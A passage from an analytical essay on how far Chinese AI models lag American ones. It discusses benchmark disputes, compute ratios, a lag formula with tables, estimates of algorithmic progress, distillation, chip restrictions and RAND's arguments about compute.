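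Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, caused a similar dispute. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models on cyber tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of exploiting a web browser's software, it never gained full control, while the best American models succeeded 20 times on average.

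Tests that make the trailing models look better than they are therefore explain much of the talk of parity. They don't explain why the lag is so much shorter than a year, because CAISI's broader evaluations, which include private tests, still put it at six to eight months. The true lag could be somewhat longer if American companies are withholding their best models, since evaluators mostly compare released models.

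### What the compute ratio predicts

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind and says the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. It says researchers would expect a lag of about 13 months from computing power alone. Its author favours making AI safe before building stronger systems, even if that means slowing down, and evidence that China depends on American help supports that position.

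The earlier formula for a lag in compute, ln *R* / ln *G*, gives an even larger number, almost 21 months if *R* is 16 and the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year. But the leader's models of a year ago also used worse algorithms, so a follower with today's algorithms can match them with less compute than they took. If algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given quality by a factor of *A* each year, and both sides have the same ones, then

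lag = ln *R* / ln(*G* × *A*)

| Yearly gain from algorithms | 3 times less compute | 10 times less | 16 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 17 months | 21 months |
| 3× | 5 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 10× | 3 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 60× | 2 months | 5 months | 6 months |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the predicted lag for a follower with a 16-fold compute deficit is 12 months, close to the 13 that 80,000 Hours cites. The measured lag of about six months fits the formula only if algorithms improve much faster than that, the follower's effective deficit is smaller than 16-fold, or the follower has help that the formula leaves out.

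The formula also assumes that the follower can use new algorithms immediately. If the follower's algorithms were a year out of date and algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a tenfold compute deficit would be equivalent to a thirtyfold one, and the lag would be 15 months instead of 10. Chinese developers must therefore be keeping up with algorithms fairly well. They publish many improvements of their own, and DeepSeek became known for getting more out of fewer chips.

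#### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the low estimate. It compares the loss of models trained between 2012 and 2023 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell slightly less than threefold a year. The uncertainty range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction a year. Aaron Scher (2025) gives the high estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which argues that later models reach an earlier model's benchmark scores with far less compute than Ho and colleagues' rate implies.

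Epoch AI's data can easily yield both kinds of estimate. Google's Gemma 3, from March 2025, scored 131 points after training on about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two years earlier, GPT-4 scored 126 points with nine times as much compute, which implies that training became about three times as efficient each year. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only nine months before Gemma 3, scored 130 points with almost twelve times as much compute as Gemma 3, which implies a thirtyfold gain a year. Both comparisons end with Gemma 3, though they start from different models and Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Claude speculative.

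Studies that measure loss capture only pre-training, whereas those that measure benchmark scores also capture gains from later training in reasoning and from tuning for particular tests. Some of what looks like better algorithms comes from copying other models. Google trained Gemma 3 partly on the outputs of a larger model, and the compute for that model doesn't appear in Gemma's total. The high figures therefore reasonably describe how fast the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls, but they greatly overstate how fast the leader's own methods improve. Any explanation of the short lag that uses these figures already includes the effect of learning from the leader's models.

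A follower with little compute may also gain less from new algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), from researchers at MIT, attributes most of the measured gains since 2012 to changes that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models gained much less. If later improvements also favor larger runs, the leader will benefit more from each one, even when it is published.

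### Learning from the leader's models

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. A model that learns to reason by trial and error may need many attempts to find one good solution, whereas distillation provides solutions that the stronger model's developer has already used compute to find.

Training on another model's answers takes little compute. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, less than 1% of the 35 trillion tokens on which Meituan trained LongCat-2.0. A similar amount of ordinary web text would make hardly any difference, so the value comes from what the answers contain.

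80,000 Hours reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap and is worth as much as four times the chips. These two figures are consistent, because cutting a 16-fold deficit to a fourfold one halves its logarithm and therefore the lag, from 13 months to six and a half. But distillation would then account for the whole difference between the predicted lag and the measured one, leaving no role for better engineering or tuning to public tests. The estimate is therefore more convincing as an upper limit.

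A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee similarly concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was also recommending penalties for this extraction, so it had reason to present it as decisive. Anthropic has counted almost 200 million suspicious exchanges and linked them to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The companies denied the accusations or did not comment.

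The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much worse on cyber tasks than on general tests. A model trained to imitate another model's answers learns mainly what its developer asked about, and American companies block many cyber questions. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the leader on cyber than overall, which doesn't fit this explanation. Moonshot denies using distillation to improve K3 and credits changes to the model's design.

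Copying can shorten a lag but can't by itself eliminate it, because the follower has to wait until the leader's model is available, collect its answers and then train on them. The follower can't copy a model that the leader keeps private.

### Foreign chips

The 16-fold ratio already reflects China's heavy use of foreign chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. If algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, a 50-fold deficit would mean a lag of 17 months instead of 12. By this rough estimate, foreign chips shorten Chinese developers' lag by about five months.

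By late 2026 the United States was restricting rented computing, and American companies were blocking more attempts at distillation. According to GSMinfo's summary of a Reuters report, Z.ai might have to delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5, from late 2026 to 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its foreign data centres, because it could not fully replace them with computing inside China. It had already given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

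Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if each new model is as good as before. If a developer releases a model every six months, its best model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, the average is six months. If all the leading Chinese developers slowed down this much, the lag would rise by about three months, from six to nine. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* had expected something similar, but later, once a single model needed millions of chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also forecasts a lag of up to nine months. Because the two kinds of restriction arrived together, it will be hard to tell which one caused any delay.

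### Putting the computing into one run

A follower with less total compute can compensate by putting a larger share of it into one training run. CSIS argued that the outcome depends on this concentration rather than on national totals. It estimated that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States, but thought that one Chinese laboratory could probably get enough of them to match the largest American runs for some years. It warned that concentrating chips in this way would no longer be enough by about 2030.

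Chinese developers had enough chips to do larger training runs in 2025, but they don't seem to have done so. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a comparison.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
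| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Alibaba's and Moonshot's models used about a fifteenth as much compute as GPT-5 and about a hundredth as much as Grok 4. The compute gap between individual training runs was therefore at least as large as the gap between the two countries, so the short lag in this period cannot be explained by China concentrating its compute in a few runs. China could still do so later. Chinese models since then have been larger, up to K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, but parameter counts alone don't show how much compute they took.

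### Does compute still decide?

In the same table, models with larger final training runs did not always score higher. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored about the same. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute, though Epoch AI calls both compute figures speculative. The best Chinese models gained about six points in the ten months between R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, with almost no increase in training compute.

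MIT FutureTech's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of many more models (809, from 2022 to 2025), comes to a different conclusion. It divided differences in performance into those due to training compute, those due to release date, which reflect progress everyone shares, and those specific to each developer. Among the most capable models, compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences. Among smaller models, know-how mattered much more, and even within one company some models were over 40 times as efficient as others.

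This is good evidence that a developer needs a lot of compute to reach the frontier. It is weaker evidence that more compute causes better models, because the companies with the most compute also have the most money and experienced staff, and developers rarely publish how much compute their best models used. The study is also consistent with the table, since a pattern across hundreds of models may not hold for a particular pair.

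The best-known exception is GPT-5, which Epoch AI concluded in 2025 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that more post-training on a smaller model improved reasoning more cheaply than further pre-training of a huge one. Epoch AI still thought scale mattered. It expected OpenAI to increase post-training until that too became expensive, and thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

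#### The experiments behind a model

The experiments a developer runs to decide how to train a model can use more compute than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only a small part went to the final training of models it released, and most went to experiments, trial runs and unreleased models. GPT-5's efficiency therefore depended partly on compute that isn't counted in its training total.

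A large lead in compute should help most with experiments, but the advantage it gives there is also the hardest to keep. Suppose one idea in twenty works and each takes 10²³ FLOP to test at a useful size. A developer that can spend 10²⁶ FLOP a year on research finds 50 good ideas, and one with a tenth of that finds five. But the follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's 950 failures if it learns which ideas worked. It can do that by reading papers, hiring people who worked on the experiments, or studying the leader's products. Just knowing that training models to reason at length works, as OpenAI showed with its o1 model in 2024, spares a follower a great deal of searching.

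Chinese developers say that a shortage of computing power holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Bloomberg reported that in January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to research on its next models, while his team used most of its own to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. Both men want more chips, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage, but Lin's account is more believable because it did not flatter his own company.

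### Fewer laboratories, experiments and users?

Lin's complaint is close to RAND's argument from 2025, which compares computing power to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make an excellent product, but it can't make much of it, try out new products or spread its costs over large sales. A compute deficit would therefore affect China's best model less than it would affect how many laboratories reach the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many people they can serve. Because each copy of a model needs chips to run on, RAND describes the result as one country having ten times as many AI workers as the other.

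RAND was too optimistic about China's best model. It expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but by the end of the year none had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, according to Epoch AI. The argument also fits the number of laboratories poorly. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released models near the Chinese frontier. Stanford counted 50 important models from the United States and 30 from China, according to Caixin Global, a much smaller gap than in computing power. Several laboratories can evidently share limited compute by using small runs and copied methods, although none has reached the American frontier. If they pooled their chips, China might get one better model but have fewer developers.

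On experiments there is little to go on beyond Lin's account, because developers don't publish how many they run.

RAND's prediction about users has better support. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. This revenue ratio looks similar to the ratio of computing power, but other causes would also produce it. Many Chinese companies give their best models away, and The Business Times reports a price war in which DeepSeek's and Tencent's chatbots are still free.

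A small stock of chips can also do more work with cheaper models. In one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro got less far. The price gap is smaller between models of similar ability. CAISI found V4 Pro between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable American model, depending on the test. Most of the saving therefore comes from using a weaker model, which American companies can also offer. Prices also reflect profit margins and competition, so they are only a rough guide to the computing each answer takes.

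A Chinese developer with few chips can still spread its models abroad by releasing their parameters, a possibility RAND didn't consider. An American company can download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek needs no computing power to serve that company. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. But the developer usually earns nothing from these users, and it needs income to pay for the larger training runs and experiments that would bring it closer to the leader.
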